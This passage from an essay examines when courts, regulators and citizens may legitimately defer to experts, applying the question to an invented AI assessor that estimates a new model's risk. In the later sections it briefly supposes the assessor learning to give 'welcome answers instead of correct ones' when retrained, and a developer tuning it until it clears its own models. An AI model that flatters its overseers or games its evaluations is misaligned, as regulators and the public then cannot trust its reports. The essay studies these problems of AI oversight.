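If the rule were in force, the developer in the invented case would have to take that second route. Its 300 clean records are a kind of validation study, but they are too few to support a figure as low as 1 in 1,000. A careful judge might let jurors hear about the records but exclude the figure. The developer could still offer the figure to show what the assessor had told the directors before they voted. The judge would then tell the jurors to treat it as evidence of what the directors believed, not of how dangerous the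 model was, though jurors might find it hard to keep the two apart.

### When nobody can be cross-examined

Once a judge admits an expert's testimony, cross-examination is the main way to challenge it. A lawyer can ask the expert which assumption matters most, why she ignored a certain study, and what would change her mind. If she lies, she risks prison for perjury. An AI assessor might answer the same questions fluently, but nobody could tell whether its answers described the analysis that produced its estimate, and that threat would not deter it from lying.

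The developer could call a human expert to present the estimate, but the expert could not answer these questions either. She could defend the assessor's record and explain how its builders had trained it. An expert for the other side could attack the same record, but neither expert could tell the jury whether the analysis contained a mistake.

The committee's note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. That might prevent blind trust, but it would not help jurors decide how much trust is reasonable.

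Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, proposes extending the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. The rule against hearsay generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else said as proof that it is true, and Bellin would use its exceptions to decide which AI statements a jury may hear. No existing rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, according to the abstract of his article, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is to bring the original speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's rule could still keep an unsupported estimate away from a jury. But if the existing exceptions applied to AI unchanged, a developer might argue that its assessor's routine reports were business records,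 which courts often admit without hearing from whoever made them.

If the people suing had access to the assessor, they could run it a thousand times and change one detail each time, which they could not do with a person. If its estimate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 when they changed only the developer's name, any juror would understand what was wrong. If the estimate stayed the same, they would have learned less, because a system can make the same mistake every time. Under the committee's note, judges should consider whether opponents and independent evaluators have had such access, but with the rule stalled, the people suing would have to persuade a judge to order it.

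## When may citizens of a democracy defer to experts?

Unlike a judge or jury relying on an expert to settle one dispute, a government that relies on experts makes rules for everyone, including people who distrust those experts and had no part in choosing them. In *Citizen Knowledge*, Herzog (2024) describes democracy as the members of a society deciding its fate together on an equal footing, and says they need knowledge to do this. But few citizens know much about reactor safety or epidemics, and nobody could learn enough to judge every public decision.

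Hardwig argued that a layperson can rationally believe an expert whose evidence she could not understand. The claim that the expert's decision binds her goes further, because a state can punish people who break its rules even if they never believed the experts behind those rules.

### Dahl's case against guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl examined the oldest rival to democracy, rule by "guardians", a small group whose superior knowledge and virtue supposedly qualify them to govern. Plato described such a system in the *Republic*. Dahl tested the idea on nuclear weapons because he thought they made the strongest case for it, since few subjects are as complicated and none could affect more people. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture adapted from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) argues that guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and virtue,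 and that nobody has enough of all three.

Nuclear strategy involves moral questions, such as whether a country may retaliate against enemy cities after losing its own. Dahl saw no reason to think weapons specialists answer these questions better than other people, and he suspected their work might even dull their moral sense.

He also doubted their technical judgement. A specialist knows one field and has to make assumptions about everything else. In 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command still had no reliable emergency power supply. The officer in charge of the "football", the locked briefcase a president needs to order a nuclear strike, later wrote that no president from Johnson to Carter had been kept up to date on its contents or could open it.

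Even perfect technical knowledge would not tell anyone which risks to take. Dahl imagines two strategies. The first is more likely to prevent a nuclear war, but if it failed, almost everyone in the United States would die. The second is less likely to prevent a war, but the war would kill only about a quarter of the population. Suppose, to put numbers on his example, that the first strategy has a 1% chance of failing and the second a 4% chance. The expected share of the population killed is then the same for both:

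0.01 × 100% = 0.04 × 25% = 1%

Experts could estimate the probabilities, but they could not determine from their expertise whether a small chance of losing everyone is better or worse than a larger chance of losing a quarter of people.

Finally, people would have to trust guardians to serve the public and not themselves. Officials in a democracy can also abuse their power, but they hold delegated authority, which the people can take back. Guardians would hold theirs permanently unless a revolution removed them.

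This argument is good against giving experts permanent power but weaker against experts who work under elected politicians. Dahl accepts that governments need specialised knowledge most people will never have. Moore (2020), in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*, criticises political scientists for too often debating an imaginary system of pure expert rule, when every complex democracy already relies on experts and has to decide how to organise them.

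Nuclear policy remains close to guardianship. According to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, small groups of military, scientific and bureaucratic experts still make day-to-day policy in every nuclear-armed state. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* concludes that nuclear wars would be too fast and destructive for adequate democratic control, but that governments could make nuclear policy much more democratic than it is.

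### Why knowing best is not enough

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) argues that experts would not have a right to rule even if they really did know best. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy", and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and her skill alone would not be enough. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority must come from something other than consent.

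Estlund asks the reader to imagine that one religion is true, and that its followers therefore know best what the state should do. People of other faiths would be mistaken but not unreasonable, and he thinks it would be wrong to coerce them on grounds they have reason to doubt. He holds that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which includes many mistaken views but excludes some, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others.

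Knowledge still matters on Estlund's account. If people wanted only fairness from a decision procedure, they could flip a coin, since everyone would be equally unable to change the outcome. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a prisoner just because he thinks the jury made a mistake, partly because trials are much better than chance at identifying the guilty. Similarly, democratic laws can bind people even when the laws are mistaken, if the procedure that produced them is better than chance and is the most accurate of those that all qualified points of view can accept.

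In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund that "because I know best" is a far better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming that democracy was right. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund considered giving economists or graduates extra votes. He argued that some citizens could reasonably doubt that such voters would decide better, and that this defeats the proposal even if the doubts are mistaken.

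Caplan's worry about circularity is somewhat persuasive, because someone has to decide which points of view are qualified and Estlund leaves the list open. If the list included every doubt about vaccines, no health authority could justify a vaccination rule by citing its knowledge, whereas experts could justify a great deal if the list excluded everyone who rejects mainstream science.

### When expertise does give authority

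The philosopher Fabienne Peter thinks expertise is sometimes enough to settle a decision. Peter (2016), in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, describes a town deciding whether to build a bridge, where all that matters is whether the bridge would be stable. The town engineer, who is competent to judge this, concludes that it would be. Peter thinks this settles the decision, and that putting the bridge's stability to a vote would be redundant, "or perhaps even crazy".

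Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, distinguishes expert authority from good advice. If a financial expert tells you how to save for retirement, you may be foolish to ignore her, but she has no right to command you. Peter contrasts this with a rule about which side of the road to drive on. Drivers already have a reason to coordinate, and the rule turns it into a reason to drive on a particular side. Peter concludes that expertise can ground authority if the authority has real expertise or defers to people who have it, and if its directive activates a reason that people already had. If such expertise is available, a government that ignores it may lose legitimacy, even if it won an election.

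Peter thinks expertise soon reaches its limits in politics. For example, economists may disagree about whether a higher minimum wage would significantly increase unemployment. If neither side can show that the other has made a mistake, no expert can settle the question for everyone else. Citizens can still reach a legitimate decision through a procedure in which they hold one another accountable, such as public debate followed by a vote.

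The bridge is an unusually easy case because Peter stipulates that nothing matters except stability. Residents of a real town would also argue about the cost, the route and how strong a bridge has to be. Her account also needs a way to distinguish real disagreement among experts from disagreement that someone has paid for. Herzog recounts how tobacco companies funded the few scientists who doubted that smoking caused lung cancer, which helped delay regulation for decades. If experts lost their authority whenever another scientist contradicted them, any rich industry could take it away by funding a dissenter. Peter therefore says that experts lose their authority only when their claims are "validly" contested, but citizens may find it hard to tell when they are.

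### Citizens choose aims and experts choose means

*The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) sets out Thomas Christiano's 2012 solution, a division of labour between citizens and experts. Citizens choose the aims of society and judge how well the government has achieved them. Experts work out the means. They also act as a filter on politicians, who should not base a policy on a theory that the relevant experts reject. Christiano does not let experts choose the aims because there is no test of moral competence that everyone could accept.

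Citizens then need some assurance that the experts are competent and are pursuing the aims they were given. Christiano relies on four mechanisms:

- Solidarity: citizens can rely more on experts who share their political and moral aims.
- Overlapping understanding: people with some of the same training can follow part of an expert's reasoning. For example, a minister's adviser with an economics degree might not be able to build the central bank's model, but she could notice a strange assumption in it.
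- Competition: experts attached to rival parties look for evidence that the others have left out.
- Sanctions: experts who are dishonest or incompetent lose their reputations, political support or jobs.

A citizen can benefit from these mechanisms without knowing that they exist. Prijić-Samaržija objects that such a citizen's trust would still be blind. Even if citizens cannot assess the experts' theories, she wants them to have evidence that the experts and the checks on them are reliable. This is a modest demand. A passenger does not need to understand aircraft engines, but she should have some reason to believe that an independent inspector checks them.

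### A test: several warheads on one missile

Dahl gives an example of how hard it can be to separate aims from means. Around 1970, the United States began to deploy missiles that each carried several nuclear warheads, aimed at different targets. The Soviet Union then did the same, which made arms control harder. By the time Dahl gave his lecture, many people considered the decision a mistake, and the Pentagon was suggesting that both countries return to single-warhead missiles.

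The decision fits Christiano's division less well than it first seems to. Most Americans wanted to deter a Soviet attack without starting a war, and the number of warheads on a missile looks like a question for engineers. But the planners could make two kinds of mistake. If they did not add warheads and the Soviet Union built effective missile defences, American threats might become less credible. If they added warheads that turned out to be unnecessary, they might provoke an arms race.

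Let p be the probability that the extra warheads are needed, A the harm of not having them when they are needed, and B the harm of having them when they are not. On a simple calculation, the planners should add the warheads only if

p × A > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B ÷ (A + B)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, p has to be above 50%. If a needless arms race is nine times as bad as the other mistake, p has to be above 90%, and if it is one-ninth as bad, p only has to be above 10%. Weapons experts can help estimate p, but A and B depend on what people value and which risks they will accept, so two planners who agreed on every fact could still disagree about what to do.

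Philosophers call this problem "inductive risk". Moore explains that an expert's claim might be false, so anyone deciding whether to accept it has to weigh the consequences of relying on a false claim against those of rejecting a true one. Experts make similar choices in their own analyses, such as how much evidence they need before treating a threat as real. In the invented AI approval, a finding that the risk is below 1% would not settle whether a 1% risk is acceptable.

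The estimate of p was not purely technical either, because it depended on what the Soviet Union would do. Dahl says many critics foresaw the result using common sense about how the world works. The critics spoke up, but the planners went ahead anyway, so competition among experts did not prevent the mistake.

Christiano's division can still work in this example if the public sets the acceptable risks as well as the general aims. Experts would have to disclose the choices about risk that affect their conclusions most, so that politicians could accept or change them. They could not disclose every such choice, since a large study may contain hundreds.

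### Lafont on blind deference

Citizens who leave the means to experts often know very little about them. Cristina Lafont, who defends a form of democracy based on public deliberation, does not object to that. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes three kinds of "blind" deference:

- Informationally blind deference, in which the citizen knows nothing about the issue.
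- Reflectively blind deference, in which she has no reason at all for choosing the person to whom she defers.
- Politically blind deference, in which she has no reason to expect the decisions to match those she would make herself, if she were informed and thought about it.

She mainly objects to politically blind deference, because citizens who defer in this way no longer govern themselves. Voters defer blindly if they pick a candidate by tossing a coin, but not if they pick one who shares their values, even if they know nothing about tax law.

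Lafont thinks free consent is not enough to make deference democratic, even if people can withdraw it. Citizens who handed all political decisions to a dictator would not be living in a democracy just because they could change their minds later.

Lafont also denies that a correct decision is enough. Suppose a citizen accepts that gene editing of human embryos is permissible, but only because whoever decided this is usually right. She does not know whether it is permissible because it is harmless or because its benefits outweigh its dangers, so she cannot tell what the decision implies for her other beliefs. Lafont says the citizen can obey such a decision but cannot make it her own.

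Lafont's condition is easiest to meet when people share an aim and the remaining question is factual. Anyone who wants the town's bridge to stand has good reason to expect that they would agree with the engineer if they had the same training. The condition is much harder to meet when experts decide how much risk of nuclear war to accept. Linares (2023), in *Democracia sin atajos*, objects that Lafont's ideal demands too much thought from ordinary citizens and neglects the benefits of deferring to authorities or suspending judgement. He has a point about her requirement that citizens make decisions their own, because nobody has time to fit thousands of regulations into their other beliefs.

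### Scrutiny by some and trust by others

Perhaps only some citizens need to examine the experts. In his 2017 book *Critical Elitism*, Alfred Moore argued that public scrutiny by some people can justify trust by others. Someone who has never read a vaccine trial may know that rival scientists, journalists and campaigners would be glad to expose a fraudulent one. If they have looked and found no serious problems, that person has some reason to trust the trial. Their silence would be much weaker evidence if they could not get the data or would lose their jobs for speaking out.

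Moore's later article describes three ways to organise this scrutiny. Elected representatives can question experts on citizens' behalf, members of the public can take part directly, or campaign groups can use experts of their own. The critics need enough "interactional expertise" to discuss the scientific work in the field's own language, but they do not have to be able to do it themselves.

Outsiders may also know things the experts do not. After the Chernobyl disaster, experts from Britain's agriculture ministry considered how radioactive fallout would affect sheep in Cumbria, but overlooked what local farmers knew. The farmers could therefore have helped the experts choose better means, although under Christiano's division citizens are responsible mainly for aims.

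Citizens can also look for signs that an expert is trustworthy. In 2011 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that people with an ordinary education and access to the web can do this well enough for many public questions. Besides credentials and conflicts of interest, which Goldman also listed, they can check whether a scientist has a history of misleading people, submits her work to other scientists and answers their criticisms. They can then check whether most of the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson used these signs to explain how the public as a whole could reasonably accept climate science, though she thought many people did not make these judgements even though they could.

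Anderson's method helps most when experts have reached a consensus on a factual question. But a consensus that greenhouse gases are warming the planet does not settle how quickly a country should cut its emissions. Moore objects more generally that policy problems rarely involve one clear question, and that people's values affect which evidence they consider relevant.

Zeynep Pamuk's *Politics and Expertise* (2021) proposes institutions that would bring such choices into the open. One is a new kind of "science court". In the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's original 1967 proposal, scientists acting as judges would rule on disputed facts. In Pamuk's version, scientists on opposing sides argue before a jury of citizens, who can question their assumptions and ask what they have left out.

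Brewer would probably object that these jurors could not tell which scientist was right. That is a serious problem if the jurors have to settle a dispute about physics. It matters less if one scientist shows that the other has treated a 1% risk as negligible, because citizens are as entitled as anyone to decide whether that risk is negligible.

### Conditions for legitimate deference

These writers disagree about why democracy is valuable, but several of their accounts support the same conditions for deferring to human experts:

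- Citizens or their representatives give the experts a mandate that covers the aims and the main choices about acceptable risk.
- Rival experts, who do not depend on the first group for their jobs or their opinions, examine its work.
- Some people outside the group understand its reasons well enough to question them, and other citizens have evidence that this checking works.
- Anyone who disagrees can obtain the important evidence, object in public and get an answer.
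- The public or its representatives can remove the experts or take back their authority.

Peter would relax the first condition in a case like the bridge, where nobody has a valid reason to dispute the expert's conclusion. Lafont would add that citizens need a reason to expect the experts' decisions to match their own informed judgement.

The third condition matters most because several of the others depend on it. Rival experts can rarely find a mistake in reasoning they cannot follow, and an objector who cannot follow it does not know what to object to. The public could still dismiss the experts, but might not know that it should until a mistake had caused harm.

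## Do those conditions hold when the expert is an AI assessor?

The conditions for deferring to experts assume that the experts are people, whom a minister can appoint, rivals can criticise and the public can dismiss. An AI assessor could meet some of these conditions more easily than a human expert, because a regulator can limit its task precisely and run it as often as needed. But an AI assessor has no job or reputation to lose, and if nobody can follow its analysis, outsiders cannot question its reasons.

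### Mandate

A legislature could authorise a regulator to consult an AI assessor, just as it lets regulators consult laboratories and private firms. It would also have to decide what the assessor should be asked. Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that even an AI system that carried out every assigned task perfectly would have no authority to decide which purposes it should serve, how far people should depend on it, or who must answer for the result. On this view, a regulator may ask the assessor how likely a serious incident is, but people have to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

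Some value judgements remain even when the assessor is asked only for a probability. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, says that designing such systems involves "innumerable subtle value judgements", which people miss if they look only at the output. Someone must decide, for example, whether an attack that closes hospitals for a day counts as a serious incident, and whether the assessor's training should penalise underestimates more than overestimates. The regulator can specify both in writing. But if the assessor uses concepts that people lack, the regulator may be unable to check that it applies the written definition as intended.

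### Independence and rivals

*Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) compares language models with the human experts who advise democratic assemblies. Špecián argues that a model has no career to advance and no industry ties, whereas a human expert may hope for consulting work from the companies she assesses. He accepts that a model can still impose values it acquired in training. An AI assessor's independence therefore depends mainly on who trained it and who can change it. A developer that controlled the assessor could keep adjusting it until it cleared the developer's own models.

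A regulator could commission its own assessor and charge developers for it. But if only a few companies can build a good enough assessor, the regulator might have to buy one from the developer seeking approval or from a competitor that would benefit from a delay in that approval.

Špecián also suggests that AI advisers debate one another and write dissenting opinions. This could work well in a parliament, whose members can judge many of the arguments. If two assessors' analyses were opaque, a debate could show the regulator that they disagreed, but the regulator, like a jury, could not tell which was right.

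The regulator would learn more by having the second assessor look for evidence that people can check, such as a prompt that gets the model to carry out a cyberattack. Such a prompt would count against the first assessor's estimate even if no one understood how the second assessor had found it.

### The missing reasons

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, gives the best-known argument that opaque algorithms make government less legitimate. By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He modelled his argument on Estlund's objection to rule by experts:

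1. A legitimate public decision procedure must allow people to participate in it and comprehend it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher thinks a general description of an algorithm is too little, though he does not think everyone needs to know every detail. If a tax office tells citizens that its algorithm selects those most likely to be evading tax, he argues that treating them as moral equals also requires letting them scrutinise the factors the algorithm uses. In the invented case, the public would have only the general description.

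Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem. If nobody can interpret the algorithm, nobody can review it. If only a few experts can, everyone else has to depend on them, and the result is the rule by experts that Estlund rejected. Danaher also doesn't think that giving each citizen an AI assistant would help. He points to chess teams of people and computers, in which top players could be a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. A citizen might likewise get the best results from her assistant by deferring to it.

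The first premise is the most doubtful. Few people understand how their government regulates aircraft engines, and this does not seem to make the regulations illegitimate. Danaher replies that relying on experts is a compromise that people should improve on if they can. He may be right, but his reply suggests that it can be enough for some outsiders to understand, as Moore's account of public scrutiny also implies. Opaque evidence fails even this weaker test, because no outsider understands it.

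Lazar asks for less. He argues that people who govern others must have the right to do so and must do it properly, and that the community must be able to check both. Those in power therefore owe explanations to the whole political community, not only to the person a decision affects. If publishing an explanation would be dangerous, they can give it privately to elected representatives, as an army should when it uses AI against an enemy.

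Lazar does not require a technical account of how the AI model works. He lists other things a community needs to know, and a regulator could supply some of them.

| What the community needs to know | What the regulator could say about the assessor |
|---|---|
| Who authorised the decision, and which people contributed to it | All of this, from its own records |
| What evidence the system used | Which data it received, but not how much each item mattered |
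| Which rules it applied | The rules people gave it, but not those it formed in training |
| Whether small changes would alter the result | A good deal, after running it many times with altered inputs |
| Whether it decided for the right reasons | Nothing reliable, if its concepts are ones people lack |

The last row matters to Lazar because he values collective self-determination. He thinks someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The argument is less persuasive when the source is reliable. A sailor who follows tide tables she could not calculate still seems to be in charge of her voyage. But she chose the destination, and somebody could explain the tables to her.

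### Explanations that people can use

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) starts from the premise that individuals under an institution's power need to be able to represent their interests to decision-makers, adjust their behaviour to the rules, and get mistakes corrected. Vredenburgh calls this "informed self-advocacy".

Vredenburgh gives the example of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh thinks most people would not have known they had grounds to complain. They can learn from a score that something went against them, but they also need to know why anyone considers the score relevant. Similarly, people who learned only that the new model's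 risk was 1 in 1,000 would not know what to dispute.

The explanations she has in mind can be simple. Institutions may use complicated algorithms if they can state the general rules and provide free experts to help people use them. For a decision that distributes benefits, the expert could be an AI system. But when a high-stakes decision distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that keep people from learning how to comply.

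This prohibition does not quite fit people who live near a hospital that the new model might disable, because they are not trying to comply with anything. Their complaint would be that they could not argue effectively against the permit. The prohibition fits the developer better, because if the assessor rejected a model and nobody could say why, the developer would not know what to change.

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, asks what should happen when a decision-maker and the person affected accept different kinds of justification. A bank might defend refusing a loan by citing the past success of its machine learning methods, while the customer doubts those methods. If the bank's standards always prevail, accountability becomes a formality, but if the customer's always do, anyone can block a sound decision. Binns's solution is "public reason", the idea that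 those who exercise power must justify it by standards that all reasonable people could accept.

The regulator can justify only part of its reliance on the assessor in this way. Reasonable people can accept a count of 300 systems and the statistics that put the risk below about 1%, but they have no shared standard for judging the analysis behind the lower figure. Binns says that if a decision-maker can say only that a neural network produced a result, people may decide that the justification "fails by default". He adds that a system's goal can matter more than its mechanism, so it may be enough to know, for example, whether a search engine favours popular results or new ones. But people already accept the assessor's goal, which is an accurate estimate, and want to know whether the assessor achieved it.

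### Are human experts any clearer?

Defenders of AI reply that human minds are opaque too. People often invent reasons for their decisions after making them. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether critics were holding algorithms to a higher standard than humans. Lazar answers that institutions can record the procedure an official followed, the evidence she used and the rationale she gave, and others can check these without reading her mind.

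The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure gave a similar answer in 2021, arguing that comparing a brain with a neural network leaves out the social side of human reasoning. People who make public decisions argue with colleagues, write reasons for others to criticise and face appeals, and these practices make up for some of the limits of individual minds. Maclure concluded that organisations that automate important decisions should be legally required to explain and justify them.

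This answer weakens the claim that humans and AI are equally opaque, but it also suggests that if institutions can compensate for opaque human minds, they might compensate for an opaque AI assessor. They could do so only partly, because an official's written rationale is an argument that others can test, even if it isn't what moved her. An AI assessor can write a rationale too. If people can follow it and it supports the estimate, they can rely on it and ignore the hidden analysis. In the invented case, no such rationale supports the estimate of 1 in 1,000.

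### Reasons for the procedure

Perhaps the regulator owes people reasons for using the assessor, but not for each step the assessor takes. Juries provide some support for this view. An American jury usually convicts or acquits without giving reasons, and people accept the verdict because they have reasons to accept trial by jury. Abiri (2026) makes a related proposal in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* for AI systems whose individual decisions nobody can explain. An institution could publish stable principles stating what the system is for and what it will not do, and give people a way to have decisions reconsidered.

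A jury hears its evidence in public, however, and an appeal court can ask whether that evidence was enough to convict. Reasons for trusting a procedure can replace reasons for a result only to the extent that people have tested the procedure. The regulator would have to show that its procedure is good enough for this particular use. Its main reason for trusting the assessor is the assessor's clean record, which is too short to support the figure of 1 in 1,000.

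A better test could change the answer. If the assessor had made thousands of forecasts about events common enough to count, and about 1 in 1,000 of the events it gave a 1-in-1,000 chance had occurred, the regulator would have a much better public reason to rely on it. The regulator would still need to show that the assessor's accuracy on common events carries over to rare ones.

### What refusing would cost

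Citizens might understand more if they used AI. Špecián points out that human experts are scarce, expensive and often bad at explaining things to laypeople. A language model can answer thousands of people at once, at whatever level they need. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, want to keep such models out of formal democratic decisions, but think the models could help people find information and hold leaders to account. A resident could ask a model what the 300 systems were, or why a clean record does not rule out a 1% risk. But if no human could understand an analysis, the model could not make it intelligible to her, and a fluent simplification might convince her that she understood it.

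Refusing to use a reliable AI assessor can also harm people. Suppose that 1 in 200 models approved by human reviewers causes a serious incident, compared with 1 in 1,000 approved by the assessor. Over 100 approvals, we would expect 0.5 incidents with human reviewers and 0.1 with the assessor. If each incident costs $200 billion, insisting on human reviewers adds an expected $80 billion in losses. The people harmed could reasonably ask why an explanation that humans can understand was worth that loss.

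Danaher takes this drawback seriously. He favours judging a procedure by both its results and its fairness, and he notes that algorithms have outperformed human experts at some predictions and might be less biased. He therefore thinks simply resisting them could be a moral mistake.

Lazar thinks opacity is tolerable in London's medical cases because trials can verify a treatment, the patient has reason to trust her doctor, and their interests are aligned. When people use AI to exercise power, often none of these conditions holds. At least the first is missing for the regulator, since nobody has verified that the assessor prevents rare incidents better than human reviewers do. If somebody did verify it, the $80 billion argument would be hard to answer.

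### Contesting, removing and punishing an assessor

People can sometimes contest an automated decision without knowing how the system reached it. Vredenburgh describes an Australian algorithm, later known as Robodebt, which was used to identify people who had received too much welfare. It assumed they earned the same amount every fortnight of the year, so it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised this general method, many people could show that their notices were wrong. An opaque AI assessor may have no simple rule to publicise. Objectors could still show that the developer had supplied false data, or submit new evidence and ask the regulator to run the assessor again. But unless an incident occurred, they could not show that the assessor had drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate data.

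A regulator can remove an AI assessor more easily than a human expert because it can stop using the assessor immediately, but it also needs a replacement. Yao warns of "capacity dissolution", in which people gradually lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair work that they have delegated. Each time the assessor succeeds, people miss another chance to practise, and nobody notices the loss while the results look good. A regulator that dismissed its human reviewers after a hundred clearances might be unable to do without the assessor after two hundred more. It could reduce this danger by having people assess some models independently and by periodically testing whether they could take over.

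An assessor cannot meet the last condition, exposure to sanction or shame. Retraining may correct its errors, but nothing suggests that the assessor would regard retraining as a disgrace or take more care to avoid it. If the regulator retrained the assessor whenever its answers were unwelcome, the assessor might learn to give welcome answers instead of correct ones. Sanctions would have to fall on people and companies instead, such as those who built the assessor, vouched for it or chose to rely on it.

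### Would people accept the decision?

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an online experiment, published in 2020, that tested how 572 people viewed European Union decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most opportunity to take part. They rated the quality of the process and its results no differently when politicians worked with AI than when politicians decided alone. They tended to consider decisions by AI alone illegitimate. This suggests that people might accept a regulator that used an AI assessor but reject an AI assessor that issued permits itself. Most people had never used a capable chatbot in 2020, so opinions may have changed since.

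People can also approve of what an AI system produces on a divisive subject. Lazar and Manuali describe a 2025 study by Fish and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to write statements representing participants' views on abortion policy. Afterwards, 84% said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This shows that the statements were accurate, but not that the participants would have let GPT-4 decide the policy.

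Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy, which these studies measure. He argues that good performance does not guarantee it. Social media companies gave far more people a way to publish and organise, yet many users asked why a few firms should set the rules for public speech. He cites research by Tom Tyler showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them clearly.

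A regulator has a practical reason to care about public acceptance, because people who reject its authority may not cooperate with it. But acceptance does not show that they have good reason to accept the permit. People might trust the assessor because it writes well, or because nobody has told them that its record supports only a 1% bound. They might also reject a sound decision only because it involved AI. A survey would be more informative if participants first learned what the record supports and how much of the damage the developer could pay for. Even then, informed people can all make the same mistake.

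### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Even with an estimate from the assessor, the regulator in the invented case has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose it simply compares the public benefit of the model's first year with the expected loss. The assessor's figure implies an expected loss of $200 million, and the 1% bound implies $2 billion. This leaves three possibilities:

- If the benefit is below $200 million, the regulator should refuse the permit even if the assessor is right.
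- If the benefit is above $2 billion, the regulator can justify the permit from the 300 records alone, provided that the new model resembles the earlier systems.
- If the benefit is between those amounts, the permit may depend on an analysis that nobody can follow.

For example, a benefit of $1 billion would justify a risk of up to 1 in 200. The assessor estimates a much lower risk, but the record cannot rule out one above 1 in 200.

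These limits themselves depend on a value judgement. The comparison treats every dollar of loss alike, whoever bears it. A legislature might decide that losses the developer cannot pay should count double, because they would fall on people who gain little from the model. The $200 billion incident would then count as

$20 billion + 2 × $180 billion = $380 billion

and the limits would rise to $380 million and $3.8 billion. A model with a benefit of $3 billion could get a permit on the strength of the record under the first rule but not under the second, although its risk would be the same. The assessor could calculate the consequences of either rule, but the choice between them belongs to the public and its representatives.

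The regulator could defer to the assessor more readily if it raised an alarm. If the assessor put the risk at 1 in 20, the regulator could reasonably postpone the permit while people looked for a danger they could confirm. A mistaken delay would cost the developer money and deprive the public of some benefits, whereas a mistaken approval could cost $200 billion. But the regulator should set a time limit on the delay, because the developer cannot rebut an estimate nobody can explain and could otherwise wait indefinitely.

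## Who is responsible when everyone relied on something nobody understood?

Suppose the regulator grants the permit, the board votes for release, and the new model causes a $200 billion incident within a year. The AI assessor had badly underestimated the risk. The developer says it relied on the assessor. The auditor it hired to check the safety case relied on the developer's account of the assessor's work, and the board relied on the auditor. If relying on someone else excuses each of them, nobody is to blame for the incident.

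### Machines nobody can predict

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He was writing about machines that go on learning while people use them, such as lifts that adapt to the movements of passengers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires her to know how it will behave and to be able to act on that knowledge.
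2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manufacturer answers for a machine that departs from its specification, and the operator answers for misusing it.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour as it runs, in ways that neither of them can predict, even in principle.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control, and nobody else has more.
5. So nobody is responsible for what the machine does as a result of its learning.

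Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which no one can be held responsible in the traditional sense.

The first premise is too strong if it requires predicting exactly what the machine will do. Someone who keeps a vicious dog in an unfenced garden cannot predict whom it will bite or when, but she can foresee that it may bite somebody. In the invented case, the directors knew that a serious incident was possible, because the assessor had given them a probability for it. They could not have known that the probability was wrong, or why. Matthias's argument is therefore a better excuse for believing the estimate than for the incident.

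### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding any one person responsible when many contributed to an outcome. He was writing about government, where a harmful policy may pass through dozens of offices.

Thompson argued for judging each person by what she contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused her. Ignorance is a poor excuse on his account if an official should have realised that mistakes of the general kind that occurred were likely, even if she could not have foreseen the particular one. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because a minister may have had no way of knowing about the mistake or preventing it. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation equally, because that treats a clerk who typed an order like the official who wrote it.

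In the invented approval, Matthias's problem and Thompson's make each other worse. Nobody could examine the assessor's reasoning, so each person relied on somebody else's confidence in it. The file still contains three human signatures, which look like three checks. If the developer, the auditor and the board each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a flaw, one flaw in eight would get past all of them, but half would get through if the auditor and the board merely repeated the developer's conclusion.

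Thompson's test still gives a partial answer. The directors could not have found the assessor's mistake, but they should have realised that 300 clean records cannot support a figure of 1 in 1,000, and that the auditor had no better evidence for it than they did.

### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of four problems, a gap in culpability. It points out that bureaucracies and companies can produce such gaps without learning machines. Opaque AI makes it harder still to show that someone intended, foresaw or controlled what happened.

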